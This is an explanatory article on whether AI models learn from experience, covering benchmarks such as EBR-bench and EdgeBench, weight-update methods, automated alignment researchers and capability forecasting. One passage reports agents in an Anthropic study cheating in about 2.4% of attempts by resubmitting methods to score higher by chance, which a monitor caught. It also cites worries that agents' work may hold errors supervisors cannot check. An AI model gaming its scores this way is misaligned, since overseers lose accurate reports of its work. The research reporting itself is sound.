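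The differences at the top of the table are too small to be meaningful. The margins of error for the four largest gains overlap, and the true margins are probably wider than the published ones because Asawa and colleagues ran most systems five times with memory but only once without it, and the margins reflect only the runs with memory. On the bug fixes, GPT-5.4's score without memory ranged from 8.1 to 10.0 out of 19 depending on the harness, a spread larger than most of the gains in the series.

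The average also hides large differences between the series. Applying the formula to each one separately gives these normalised gains for Sonnet 4.6 with plain context:

| Series | Normalised gain |
|---|---|
| Sales forecasts | 71% |
| Database questions | 25% |
| Radio scans | 24% |
| Bug fixes | 23% |
| Disease studies | 7% |
| Poker | 3% |

Without the sales forecasts, the average would drop from 25% to 16%. In that series, the system receives one store's figures each year and has to forecast sales for three stores, so keeping old data helps a lot. Poker and the disease studies require more interpretation, because a player has to infer an opponent's habits from many hands and an epidemiologist has to reconcile studies that use different variables. The systems seem to be much better at keeping facts than at drawing general lessons from them.

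Experience sometimes made a system worse. Five of the twelve systems did worse with memory at poker, and seven did in the disease series. At poker, for example, Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds without memory and 115 with a notepad (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets).

After scoring 0.945, one forecasting agent decided that it had overestimated sales in New York, and it predicted flat sales of about 228 a year for a bed frame. Its next score was 0.936. It then decided that it had underestimated the bed frame's sales and predicted growth of 16% a year, to 580 by 2040. The score covered 75 separate forecasts, so a drop of 0.009 gave almost no information about the bed frame forecast.

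Asawa and colleagues also examined how well lessons carry over after a change, such as a new poker opponent. They split the normalised gain into the part from the first problem after each change and the part from all other problems. For GPT-5.4 with plain context and for ACE, nearly all of the gain came from the other problems. This suggests that these systems adapt to current conditions but carry little over to new ones. But the gain from problems right after a change would be small even for an excellent learner, because there are few such problems (3 of the 90 radio scans, counting the very first scan) and the formula weights each part by its number of problems.

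The models in the study are from spring 2026 or earlier. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that two newer models now top Epoch's index of overall capability, so the current limit may be higher than 25.4%.

### The same board game, ten or thirty times

Epoch tested whether models improve with practice at a single, unchanging task. In *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), Ou and Burnham had models play Earthborne Rangers, a card-based wilderness exploration game obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it. The benchmark, EBR-bench, covers the first five days of the game's campaign, which take a person two to four hours and contain 21 objectives. The models had the rulebook, a card database and a map, and could take notes. They played 10 or 30 times and were told that only the last fifth of their playthroughs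 would count.

In the first results, which Epoch published on July 1, 2026, the scores of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed roughly flat over 30 playthroughs. An experienced human player had completed 20 of the 21 objectives, far more than any of the models. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did better than models from a year earlier, but only because their scores started higher.

Poor tactics explain much of the shortfall. Dangers in the game remove cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert loses about 0.6 cards per round and plays about 15 rounds a day. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 lost 2.1 cards per round and did not get better at this with practice. They played about 7.7 rounds a day, closer to the 5.3 rounds of random play than to the expert's 15.

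The models also explored very little. Players build their own deck before each playthrough, and the best deck may allow twice as many objectives as the worst. Even a coarse classification gives 32 types of deck. There is no penalty for trying a strange deck during practice, yet every model used a single type in at least half of its practice playthroughs, and some used only one. Opus 4.8 tried only about a quarter as many decks as the older GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.1.

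Ou and Burnham then gave the models a strategy guide with all the advice one experienced player could think of. The guide added 2 to 3.5 objectives, which they considered modest for something close to an answer key. Epoch later wrote a better guide, with a recommended deck and step-by-step instructions, and the effect was larger. The models could evidently use good advice but had not worked it out for themselves, and the small effect in July was partly due to the first guide's quality.

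### From flat scores to a perfect one

The July result is already out of date. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a control was added at the end of that month. A model's main score is now its better result from the last two of ten playthroughs. In the control, the model gets only two playthroughs and must do its best immediately. The learning score is the difference between the two scores.

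Learning scores were at first negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, in one setting, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and other frontier models completed two to three more. These gains are direct evidence that some models now improve with practice at a complex game. Epoch also observed that more capable models took better notes.

The size of the improvement is less certain. Scores depend partly on when the harness summarises the model's history. Summarising at 250,000 tokens instead of near the limit of the context window raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points, or almost three objectives, but lowered Claude Fable 5's by 11.9 points. The timing of the summary can therefore affect scores as much as eight extra playthroughs. Epoch now usually runs each model only five times.

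The tests may also understate what the models could learn. Generality Labs, an auditing organisation that Epoch hired, found that agents filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them. It suggested forcing the agents to reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch declined because it regards keeping good notes as part of the ability it wants to measure, but it agreed that a different setup could produce better results.

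GPT-6 Astra's scores are harder to interpret. According to a summary of Epoch's October 7 update on Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page, Astra achieved a perfect score in over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which lets a player avoid much of the difficulty of travel and fatigue. Earlier models had used the card less effectively, and the best of Epoch's human testers had also relied on it. Epoch has since banned the card to test learning in general rather than the discovery of "one weird trick". Epoch found that the ban made no significant difference to several other leading models.

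A perfect score could mean either that Astra found the trick during its eight practice playthroughs or that it recognised the card's power when it first read the card list, in which case its scores would have been high from the start. The main score excludes the practice playthroughs, so it would be the same either way. Astra's learning score with the card allowed would help to distinguish the two, but Epoch does not name the models behind its range of two to three objectives, and it no longer publishes charts of scores across playthroughs.

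Finding the card would count as learning if Astra did it through practice. Good exploration should lead a player to exploit neglected options, and people do this too. But a player who has found one dominant card has not necessarily learned to manage fatigue or plan a route, so the result is weak evidence of how Astra would do at a game without such a card.

### Twelve hours on one task

In *EdgeBench*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues at ByteDance (2026) studied how models improve within a single long task. They gave five models 134 tasks in science, software, optimisation, professional work, formal mathematics and games. Each task would take a human expert 57 hours on average. Each model attempted each task three times, for 12 hours each time. It could run its own tests and submit its work to a hidden judge, which returned a score or other feedback.

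The score at any time is the best the model has achieved so far. Averaged over all the tasks, it closely follows the curve

$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

Here t is the number of hours, S_max is the level the curve approaches, and t_mid is the time when it reaches half that level. A higher β means most of the progress happens in a narrower range of times. The average R² is 0.998, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

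Zhu and colleagues explain the curve by picturing a task as a network of partial results, where each one the model achieves helps it to reach others. If x is the share of the attainable score achieved so far, then

$$\frac{dx}{d \ln t} = \beta\, x(1-x)$$

Progress is slow at first because the model has little to build on, and slow at the end because little remains to learn. Time enters as a logarithm on the assumption that each further step in difficulty multiplies the amount of searching required. Solving the equation gives the curve above. The curve can fail if a task has strong bottlenecks, or if different tasks reach their midpoints at very different times.

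The curve for Claude Opus 4.8 matches the measured averages between 2 and 12 hours to within one point when the ceiling is 55 points, the midpoint is 0.8 hours and β is 0.93. At 12 hours, it gives 55 / (1 + (0.8/12)^0.93) = 50.9. The corresponding values for GPT-5.5 are 60 points, 0.9 hours and 0.53.

| Hours | Opus 4.8, measured | Opus 4.8, curve | GPT-5.5, measured | GPT-5.5, curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
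| 2 | 39.0 | 38.6 | 36.8 | 36.3 |
| 12 | 51.3 | 50.9 | 48.4 | 47.9 |
| 100 | – | 54.4 | – | 55.4 |

Opus is ahead at 2 and 12 hours, but GPT-5.5 would overtake it after about 56 hours and lead by one point at 100 hours. GPT-5.5 has the higher ceiling but approaches it more slowly, so it has more left to gain late in the run.

This reversal is a poor basis for a forecast. Zhu and colleagues ran the full set of tasks for only 12 hours. They ran 80 tasks for 28 hours with four models, and 18 tasks for 72 hours with two models. The curve fitted these longer runs well too, but none reached 100 hours.

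The ceiling is also hard to determine from 12 hours of data. For GPT-5.5, a curve with a ceiling of 57, a midpoint of 0.78 hours and a β of 0.63 matches the measured averages even better, to within 0.2 points. It gives 54.4 at 100 hours, the same as Opus. Two curves that are almost indistinguishable over the measured period therefore lead to different predictions about whether the order of the models will change.

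The choice of formula is also uncertain, because three other S-shaped curves fitted the data nearly as well, with typical errors of 0.40 points compared with 0.39. The best evidence that the formula can make predictions is a test in which Zhu and colleagues fitted it to the first 6.5 hours and predicted the rest of the 12 hours. The typical error was below one point for every model. However, this test extended the curve by a factor of less than two, whereas a prediction for 100 hours extends it by a factor of eight.

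### What the smooth average hides

Progress on individual tasks is much less regular than the average. Some curves rise steadily, while others stay flat for hours and then jump. Averaging over more tasks makes the formula fit better, because jumps at different times smooth out, but the curve for a single task could look very different from the formula.

In one task, a GPT-5.5 agent had to reconstruct the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. It submitted its work 224 times in 12 hours, and only 27 submissions improved its best score by at least 0.1 points. The score rose from 42.8 to 67.0. The largest jump came in the fifth hour, after the feedback had shown that the agent's model of the two black holes was the main weakness. An observer could not have predicted the timing of that jump from the average curve.

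The same average can also describe very different abilities. A score of 50 could mean that a model gets halfway through every task, or that it finishes half of them and makes no progress on the rest. After 12 hours, Opus 4.8 averaged 67.4 on software and 36.5 on optimisation, and scores for single tasks vary further within each group. Being able to predict the average therefore helps little in forecasting whether a model will soon manage a particular task.

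### Learning or longer search

A rising best score is weak evidence of learning, because luck alone can produce it. If an agent has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has a 47% chance of solving it at least once in six attempts, even if it forgets everything in between.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether repeated luck could explain the improvement, using Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks. In one condition, the agent worked continuously for 12 hours. In the other, it made six separate two-hour attempts, and only the best counted. The continuous run scored 43.0 and the separate attempts scored 36.1, so luck cannot account for all of the improvement.

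But in the continuous run, the agent kept its files as well as what it had learned. An agent with half of a working program after two hours will get further by finishing it than by starting again, even if it has learned nothing that would help it write the next one. This matters in EdgeBench, where a single task can require thousands of lines of code. The separate attempts also included some learning within each two-hour period. The 6.9-point difference is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on how much the agent learned.

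A comparison of context windows comes closer to isolating the effect of memory. On 42 tasks, Opus 4.8 did better with a window of a million tokens than with one of 200,000, although both versions could save files. The larger window's advantage was 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 after twelve. If it helped mainly by preserving lessons, one would expect the advantage to grow as lessons accumulated. It may instead have helped the model handle large amounts of material at once.

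The same difficulty also affects the study's claim that agents' learning speed doubles about every three months. Zhu and colleagues chose 18 tasks on which the models' first attempts scored about the same, and measured how much each model improved in the next two hours. The improvement grew about eightfold from GPT-5-Codex (September 2025) to GPT-5.5 (April 2026). A larger share of newer models' submissions raised their best score, though newer models did not consistently submit more often.

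Equal first attempts do not mean equal skill, though. Two programmers of different skill may both fail at first because they have misunderstood the judge's requirements. Once feedback clarifies the requirements, the better programmer will improve faster, even if they are no better at learning. The trend shows that newer agents make much better use of two hours with feedback, which matters in practice whatever the cause, but not how much of that comes from better learning.

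Continual Learning Bench separates the two better, because each problem in a series is new and an old solution rarely works on it. EdgeBench could do something similar by stopping an agent halfway and giving a fresh copy either the first agent's notes or its files. If the notes alone helped the copy with a different task of the same kind, the first agent would have learned something reusable.

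## Learned methods that are kept for later tasks

A new copy of an agent can use the original's notes because the harness saved them. Anything stored only in the activations is lost, so a model without notes could spend a day learning how a company's database works and have to start again the next morning.

Companies have reasons to keep a model's weights fixed while people use it. Transformer's article *Teaching AI to learn* notes that if a model changed with every piece of feedback, malicious users could easily corrupt it, and well-meaning users would probably make it forget its original training. To keep what a model learns in context, someone therefore has to deliberately move it into a file, the weights, or the algorithm that trains later systems. A file is easy to write but also easy to lose. A new training algorithm is much harder to find, but it can improve every system trained with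 it.

### Notes and saved code

In the simplest arrangement, the harness puts a file of notes into the next session's context or lets the model search a database of notes. Claude's memory of earlier chats works this way, according to Transformer. Saved code can preserve methods as well as facts, since a later session can run the code without working out the method again. Notes have an advantage over changes to the weights because a newer model from another company can read them. But notes take up room in the context window and help only if the model wrote down the right things and interprets them correctly later.

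In the Anthropic study *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), five agents at a time looked for ways to train bad behaviour out of small language models. Each agent began every attempt in a fresh session, with a memory file of its earlier attempts and their scores. The agents also posted their results and code to a shared forum.

With the forum, the agents closed 23.3% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, compared with 17.1% without it. Each figure comes from a single run. The full system, including the forum, closed 29.4% in a separate comparison that tested the effect of removing a literature review. Its two scores differ by about 6 points, as do the scores with and without the forum, so the forum's effect could be mostly chance.

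### Why new training erases old skills

Training a model on a new task tends to damage abilities it already had. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and they first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago.

A model with two weights, a and b, is enough to show why learning a new task can disrupt an old one. Suppose the model computes ax + by and has learned to output 2 for x = 1, y = 1, using a = 1 and b = 1. A new task requires an output of 3 for x = 1, y = 0. Gradient descent on the new task changes only a, because b has no effect when y is zero, and it stops at a = 3. The old inputs now give 4 instead of 2.

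The weights a = 3 and b = −1 would have solved both tasks, so the model had enough capacity. Training did not find this solution because nothing in the new data penalised errors on the old task. One remedy is to mix old data with the new, which is expensive when the old data is most of the internet. Another is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. It works for small changes, but Transformer describes it as unsuited to large changes in skill.

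### Three ways to learn into the weights

A model's weights can store some of the information that its context window would otherwise hold. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025), the model can attend directly to only the last 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, it takes a training step on the text it has just processed, which compresses earlier material into its weights. These steps change only certain layers in the last quarter of the network. Each updated block also has a second layer that stays fixed, to preserve what the model learned in training.

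The model needs starting weights from which such steps work well. To find them, Tandon and colleagues minimise

$$J(W_0) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{n=1}^{T} e_n\big(W_{k(n)}\big), \qquad k(n) = \left\lfloor \frac{n-1}{b} \right\rfloor$$

averaged over many texts. T is the length of the text, b is the 1,000 tokens between steps, and e_n is the error in predicting token n. The brackets around (n − 1)/b mean rounding down, so k(n) is the number of training steps the model has taken before it predicts token n, and W_{k(n)} stands for its weights at that point. The outer loop adjusts only the starting weights W_0, so it favours starting weights that improve quickly as the model reads. This is meta-learning with an inner loop that changes weights instead of activations. In a toy version, the training steps helped very little without this preparation. With it, they did almost as well as full attention,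 in which the model can look back at everything.

A version with 3 billion weights kept up with full attention as texts grew to 128,000 tokens, and it ran 2.7 times as fast at that length. However, the model returns to its starting weights, W_0, for each new text, so it loses what it learned unless someone saves the changed weights. The main results also measure how well the model predicts text, not whether it improves at later tasks.

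In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) aimed to make lasting changes to a model. Their model, SEAL, reads a passage and writes a list of its implications. It is then trained on this list and has to answer questions about the passage without seeing it. For each passage, they sampled five lists and trained the model to write more like the one that had helped most. The table shows the percentage of questions that Qwen2.5, a model with 7 billion weights, answered correctly after training on one passage or on 200 together.

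| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's own implications, before SEAL training | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and the model's own implications, after SEAL training | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on restatements of the passage helped a lot, while training on the raw passage did almost nothing. The model learned to write restatements about as useful as those of GPT-4.1, a much larger model. SEAL can also choose training settings. On eight grid puzzles from ARC, 72.5% of its choices led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before the reinforcement learning. However, Zweiger and colleagues had picked puzzles they knew this kind of training could solve.

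When the model learned a series of passages in sequence, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually declined. The reward covered only the newest passage, so training had not taught the model to retain the others. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) also points out that SEAL only supplies data and settings to a fixed update procedure, whereas a model could in principle rewrite any part of that procedure.

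Forgetting is the main target of Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. They use one model in two roles. The teacher sees a question together with a worked demonstration, while the student sees only the question. The student writes an answer y, and training pushes its probabilities towards the teacher's. In the basic form of the method, the loss is

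$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x, c)}\right]$$

Here x is the question, c is the demonstration, and π gives the probability of an answer. The loss reaches zero when the model answers the same way without the demonstration as with it. The method thus copies what the model learned in context into its weights.

Since the teacher is the same model as the student, its answers stay fairly close to what the student would have written, so training disturbs the model less. On a task that required choosing the right software tool, the teacher's answers differed from the original model's by 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for a model trained directly on the demonstrations. Shenfeld and colleagues then taught one model three skills in sequence: chemistry questions, tool use and medical reasoning. The model kept the earlier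 skills while it learned the later ones, whereas with ordinary training each skill declined as soon as training on the next one began.

They also taught the model about natural disasters from 2025, after its training data ended. It answered 89% of direct questions fully correctly and scored 98% on questions that used the new facts indirectly, compared with 80% on both after ordinary training. But a model that wasn't trained on these facts and always had the right article in its context scored 91% on the direct questions and 100% on the indirect ones. So for facts that fit in a file, giving the model a good file still works at least as well as updating its weights.

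The method takes about four times as long as ordinary training, and some forgetting remains. It also depends on how well the model already learns in context. On the chemistry questions, the model with 3 billion weights did worse than with ordinary training, but the 7-billion model did four points better and the 14-billion model seven points better. If this trend continues, better in-context learning will also make lasting changes to the weights easier. Three sizes of one model family are too few to show that it will, though, and frontier models are far larger.

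### A learning rule found by machine

Unlike a change to one model's weights, which helps that model and its copies, a better training algorithm can help systems that do not exist yet. In reinforcement learning, the central part of this algorithm is an update rule, which determines what an agent predicts and how its predictions and rewards change its behaviour. People have usually designed these rules by hand, but *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) describes one learned automatically from toy environments. Agents trained with it could play Atari games to some extent.

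A much larger search produced DiscoRL, which Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, the project page for their *Nature* paper, describe as follows:

1. A large population of agents acts in many environments. The agents make some predictions whose meaning nobody has fixed in advance.
2. A neural network shared by all the agents, the meta-network, takes in their predictions and rewards and defines the loss that each agent trains on.
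3. The system estimates how well the agents perform after learning this way.
4. It adjusts the meta-network in the direction that would have made them perform better.

The meta-network starts with random weights, so its first rule is random. The search therefore covers both what the agents predict and how they learn from those predictions. Google DeepMind's researchers still designed the agents, the meta-network and the procedure for improving it.

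The researchers first ran the search on 57 Atari games. They used the resulting rule, Disco57, without adjustment to train new agents on two other collections, ProcGen (games with randomly generated levels) and DMLab-30 (tasks in three-dimensional worlds). They then added those environments to the search to produce a second rule, Disco103. They tested both rules on Crafter (a survival game), NetHack (a dungeon game) and Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes), none of which had been included in either search.

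Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL matched or beat the best existing methods on several difficult benchmarks. It also worked well in new environments with very different inputs and possible actions from those in the search, and for much larger agents. The rules improved as the search environments became more numerous, varied and complex, much as small transformers learned more general procedures from more diverse tasks. Some of the predictions that had no set meaning turned out to forecast large rewards and how random the agent's later choices would be.

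DiscoRL is the clearest case of a machine finding a general learning method that people can keep and reuse. The search for Disco57 took a lot of computation. *GREMLIN* (2026), a small-scale follow-up, puts it at about 600 million steps in each game, or 34.2 billion in total. DiscoRL has been used to train agents in games and simulations, so its results give little indication of whether a similar search would find a better way to train language models, where a single training run can cost far more than an Atari agent's.

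### Language models as researchers

The agents that Chen and colleagues studied look for training methods differently, by reading papers and running experiments. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and was asked to reduce one of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception or giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, in an open-weights model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The agent wrote a program that trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, received a score, and repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

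The score was the geometric mean of results on three to five benchmarks, which penalizes uneven progress. Closing 60% of the gap on each of two benchmarks gives 60%, while closing 90% on one and 10% on the other gives 30%. The rules barred agents from copying a stronger model's answers and disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

The agents found methods that improved all ten behaviours. The top methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The selected methods still helped on models up to 4.7 times as large. Each method is a program, so other people can run it on later models, though the agents' own weights never changed.

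Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not test or revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea that preserved the model's abilities scored above zero, so the best human idea was very easy to beat. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison either.

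Most of the methods were variations on published ones. For the problem of models giving in to users, 98% of proposals trained the model on its own better answers, much like a 2023 method. When Chen and colleagues forced two agents to be more original, results on an independent behavioural audit improved for one problem and got worse for the other. Searching known techniques can still be valuable research, but it is weaker evidence that language models can invent new kinds of algorithms.

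In another test, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit, close to the released model's 72%. But the agent had been optimising for that audit, so the result may overstate how close the two models are in general.

The agents also need a result they can measure. About 2.4% of their attempts involved cheating, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance, and a monitor could catch this because the rules were clear. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research involves vaguer tasks that people cannot easily check. On such tasks, agents could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither they nor their supervisors notice, even without trying to deceive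 anyone.

### The dispute over continual learning

In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning in language models a "huge huge problem". He thought it would hold back general intelligence and that nobody would solve it within the next few years. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with him some months later. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in August that the company had some evidence that the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that it would be solved in a satisfying way in 2026.

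Transformer, which reported these statements, also quotes people who doubt the problem matters so much. The researcher Nathan Lambert expects further scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning without a special solution. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks language models would transform the world even if they never learned continually. So someone could accept Patel's view of the difficulty and still expect rapid progress.

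Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a solution. Transformer treats learning as a change to the weights, which makes a notebook only a workaround. A good notebook does count if lessons only have to last and improve later work. Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik want more than either of these standards requires. In a paper from March 2026, they propose a controller that decides when a system should learn by watching and when by acting. They would train the controller over millions of simulated lifetimes, according to The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own*. This would again be meta-learning, but so far it is only a proposal.

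Douglas's prediction has probably not come true in the stronger sense, judging by the evidence published up to November 2026. The methods of Tandon, Zweiger and Shenfeld work on models with 1 to 14 billion weights, and nobody has publicly shown a frontier model that keeps updating its weights while in use without forgetting. Researchers were still working out the basics in October, when *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) offered a theory of when self-distillation and ordinary training overwrite earlier skills.

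There has been real progress in the weaker sense. By October, several frontier models were using their notes to improve with practice at Epoch's board game, which they had not done in July. But the best system in Continual Learning Bench in June had closed only about a quarter of the gap to a perfect score. A company may have better methods that it has not published. Without a definition of "satisfying", the prediction is hard to score, because Douglas and Patel could each claim to have been right based on the same results.

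### Whether kept methods speed up later progress

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to reach the error level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. They wanted to know whether this progress can speed itself up, with better methods producing more capable models that find further methods faster.

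Their model describes this with elasticities, where the elasticity of one quantity to another is the percentage change in the first that follows from a 1% rise in the second. Let A be the efficiency of training algorithms, Ȧ the rate at which it improves, and C the capabilities of AI systems. Progress accelerates without additional people or computing power if

$$\varepsilon_{\dot A, A} + \varepsilon_{\dot A, C}\,\varepsilon_{C, A} > 1$$

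The first term measures how existing methods affect the search for new ones. It is usually well below 1, because the easy discoveries come first. The second term measures the feedback loop through AI, in which better algorithms raise capabilities and greater capabilities speed up research. If the first term were 0.3, the second would have to be more than 0.7 for the sum to pass the threshold of 1. Below that threshold, growth slows unless companies keep adding staff and computing power, which they have been doing.

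Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each additional point on Epoch's capabilities index has raised the productivity of AI research by about 9% since coding agents appeared. This feedback is substantial, but they estimate that the figure would have to be at least 15% to sustain an acceleration by itself. Over ten points, 9% compounds to a factor of 2.4 and 15% to a factor of 4. They call the calculation rough because it relies on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers' work, and they see evidence that the 9% figure is rising. The estimate also covers every way in which AI helps with research, so it does not isolate the contribution of models that keep what they learn.

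Even if the loop crossed the threshold, it might not stay above it. Suppose training has two parts that cost the same, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. The total cost falls from 2 units to 1.1, so training as a whole becomes only 1.8 times as efficient, and further work on that part can never make it more than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources. The agents at Anthropic had that advantage because they got a score after every half-hour of training, but Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only over days of work and take many long runs to measure.

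## How capability forecasts are made and how they have fared

The estimate by Cunningham and colleagues concerns the pace of AI progress as a whole. Someone could know that pace exactly and still have no idea whether next year's models will be able to plan a clinical trial. "What will AI be able to do?" can mean any of three questions:

- How capable will AI systems be overall by a given date?
- Which particular abilities will appear, and when?
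- What will a system that already exists turn out to do once people use it?

Forecasts of overall progress can be good even when forecasts of particular abilities are poor. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares this to weather forecasting, where the average for a season is easier to predict than the weather on a single day because single values vary much more than averages do.

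Forecasting what a released system will do is a separate problem, because its behavior can change without new training. Ganguli and colleagues give the example of AI Dungeon, a game whose makers had adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing. With the right inputs, players got it to discuss any topic. More recently, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games rose from 13.3% to 96.7% with the same weights and a different harness. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) had already listed the difficulty of estimating capabilities among 18 open problems, partly because evaluations took too little account of scaffolding (another word for the harness).

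### What "harder" would mean

The claim that forecasting is getting harder needs a measurable meaning before anyone can test it. There are at least three candidates.

A forecaster's 80% ranges are well calibrated if about 80% of results fall inside them. If forecasters once needed five-year ranges to achieve this and now need fifteen-year ranges for the same kind of question, forecasting has become harder.

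Scores on resolved forecasts get worse. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 70% to an event that occurred scores 0.09, one who gave it 10% scores 0.81, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The useful forecast horizon has shrunk if forecasting methods no longer beat a naive guess as far ahead as they used to. A naive guess might be that nothing will change, or that next year's change will equal last year's. For example, trend lines might once have beaten such guesses three years ahead but now do so only one year ahead.

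Forecast errors can grow even if forecasting has not become harder. Suppose a forecaster always underestimates the speed of progress by 20%. If a benchmark score rises by 10 points in a year, the forecast will be 2 points too low, and if it rises by 20 points, the forecast will be 4 points too low. The error doubles even though the forecaster judges speed as well as before. The error from guessing no change also doubles, from 10 points to 20, so comparing the forecaster's error with that one is a fairer test of whether forecasting has become harder.

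### From computing power to loss

The most precise forecasts concern the training loss. A scaling law relates the loss a model reaches to the resources that went into training it. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used form:

$$\mathcal{L}(p,d) = \epsilon + \frac{\zeta}{p^{\iota}} + \frac{\eta}{d^{\kappa}}$$

Here p is the number of weights and d is the amount of training data. The constant ε is the part of the loss that remains however large both become. Researchers train a series of small models, fit ε and the other constants to the results, and use the formula to predict the loss of a larger model. Since the computing power c needed for training is proportional to p times d, the best division of a fixed budget between the two gives

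$$\mathcal{L} - \epsilon \;\propto\; c^{-\frac{\iota\kappa}{\iota+\kappa}}$$

If ι and κ were both 0.4, for example, the exponent would be −0.2. Ten times the computing power would then cut the reducible loss by 37%, and a hundred times would cut it by 60%.

Such a forecast assumes that many things stay fixed, including the model's design, the kind of data and the quality of the tuning. The two most influential studies disagreed about how to divide a computing budget between model size and data. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) concluded that the number of weights should grow much faster than the amount of data, and as a result companies trained their early large models on too little data. "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022) found that both should grow at the same rate.

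Lourie and colleagues trace much of the unreliability to hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training, such as the learning rate. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million weights. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, no clear law appeared. A law fitted with 256 combinations accurately predicted the loss of a model with 268 million weights. They still warn that extrapolating the loss compounds small errors.

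A law of this kind also contains no dates, so using it to forecast capabilities in 2030 requires predicting how much computing power companies will buy and how much their training methods will improve.

### From loss to particular tasks

The link between loss and what a model can do is much weaker. Ganguli and colleagues report that GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion weights got under 1% of three-digit additions right, while the 13-billion-weight model got 8% right and the 175-billion-weight model got 80%. Loss fell smoothly over the same range, so forecasters could not have used it to predict where accuracy would jump.

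In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how often task performance follows the loss in a simple, predictable way. It did so on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, performance fell as the loss improved, went up and down, was too noisy to extrapolate, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

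A regular pattern may depend on details of the test. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, performance rose and fell in one research group's models but improved steadily in another's. The groups used different model designs and different numbers of answer choices. Lourie, Hu and Cho relied on existing data from two projects, so the 39% figure may not hold for other tasks or for frontier models. They also think better measurement methods might make more tasks predictable.

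Lourie and colleagues' 2026 paper relies on a finding that models trained on the same data have the same abilities when they reach the same loss, even if their sizes and designs differ. So a forecaster may know that two future models will be equally good at chemistry without knowing how good. In-context learning may be an exception. Xie and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM on the same documents, and the two had nearly equal losses but differed in how well they learned from examples in the prompt.

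### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if small models lack it, large models have it, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small ones. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that they catalogued 137 examples. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the apparent jumps in ability came mostly from the way researchers scored the answers. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the share of answers that are entirely right rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, GPT-3's progress in arithmetic looked smooth.

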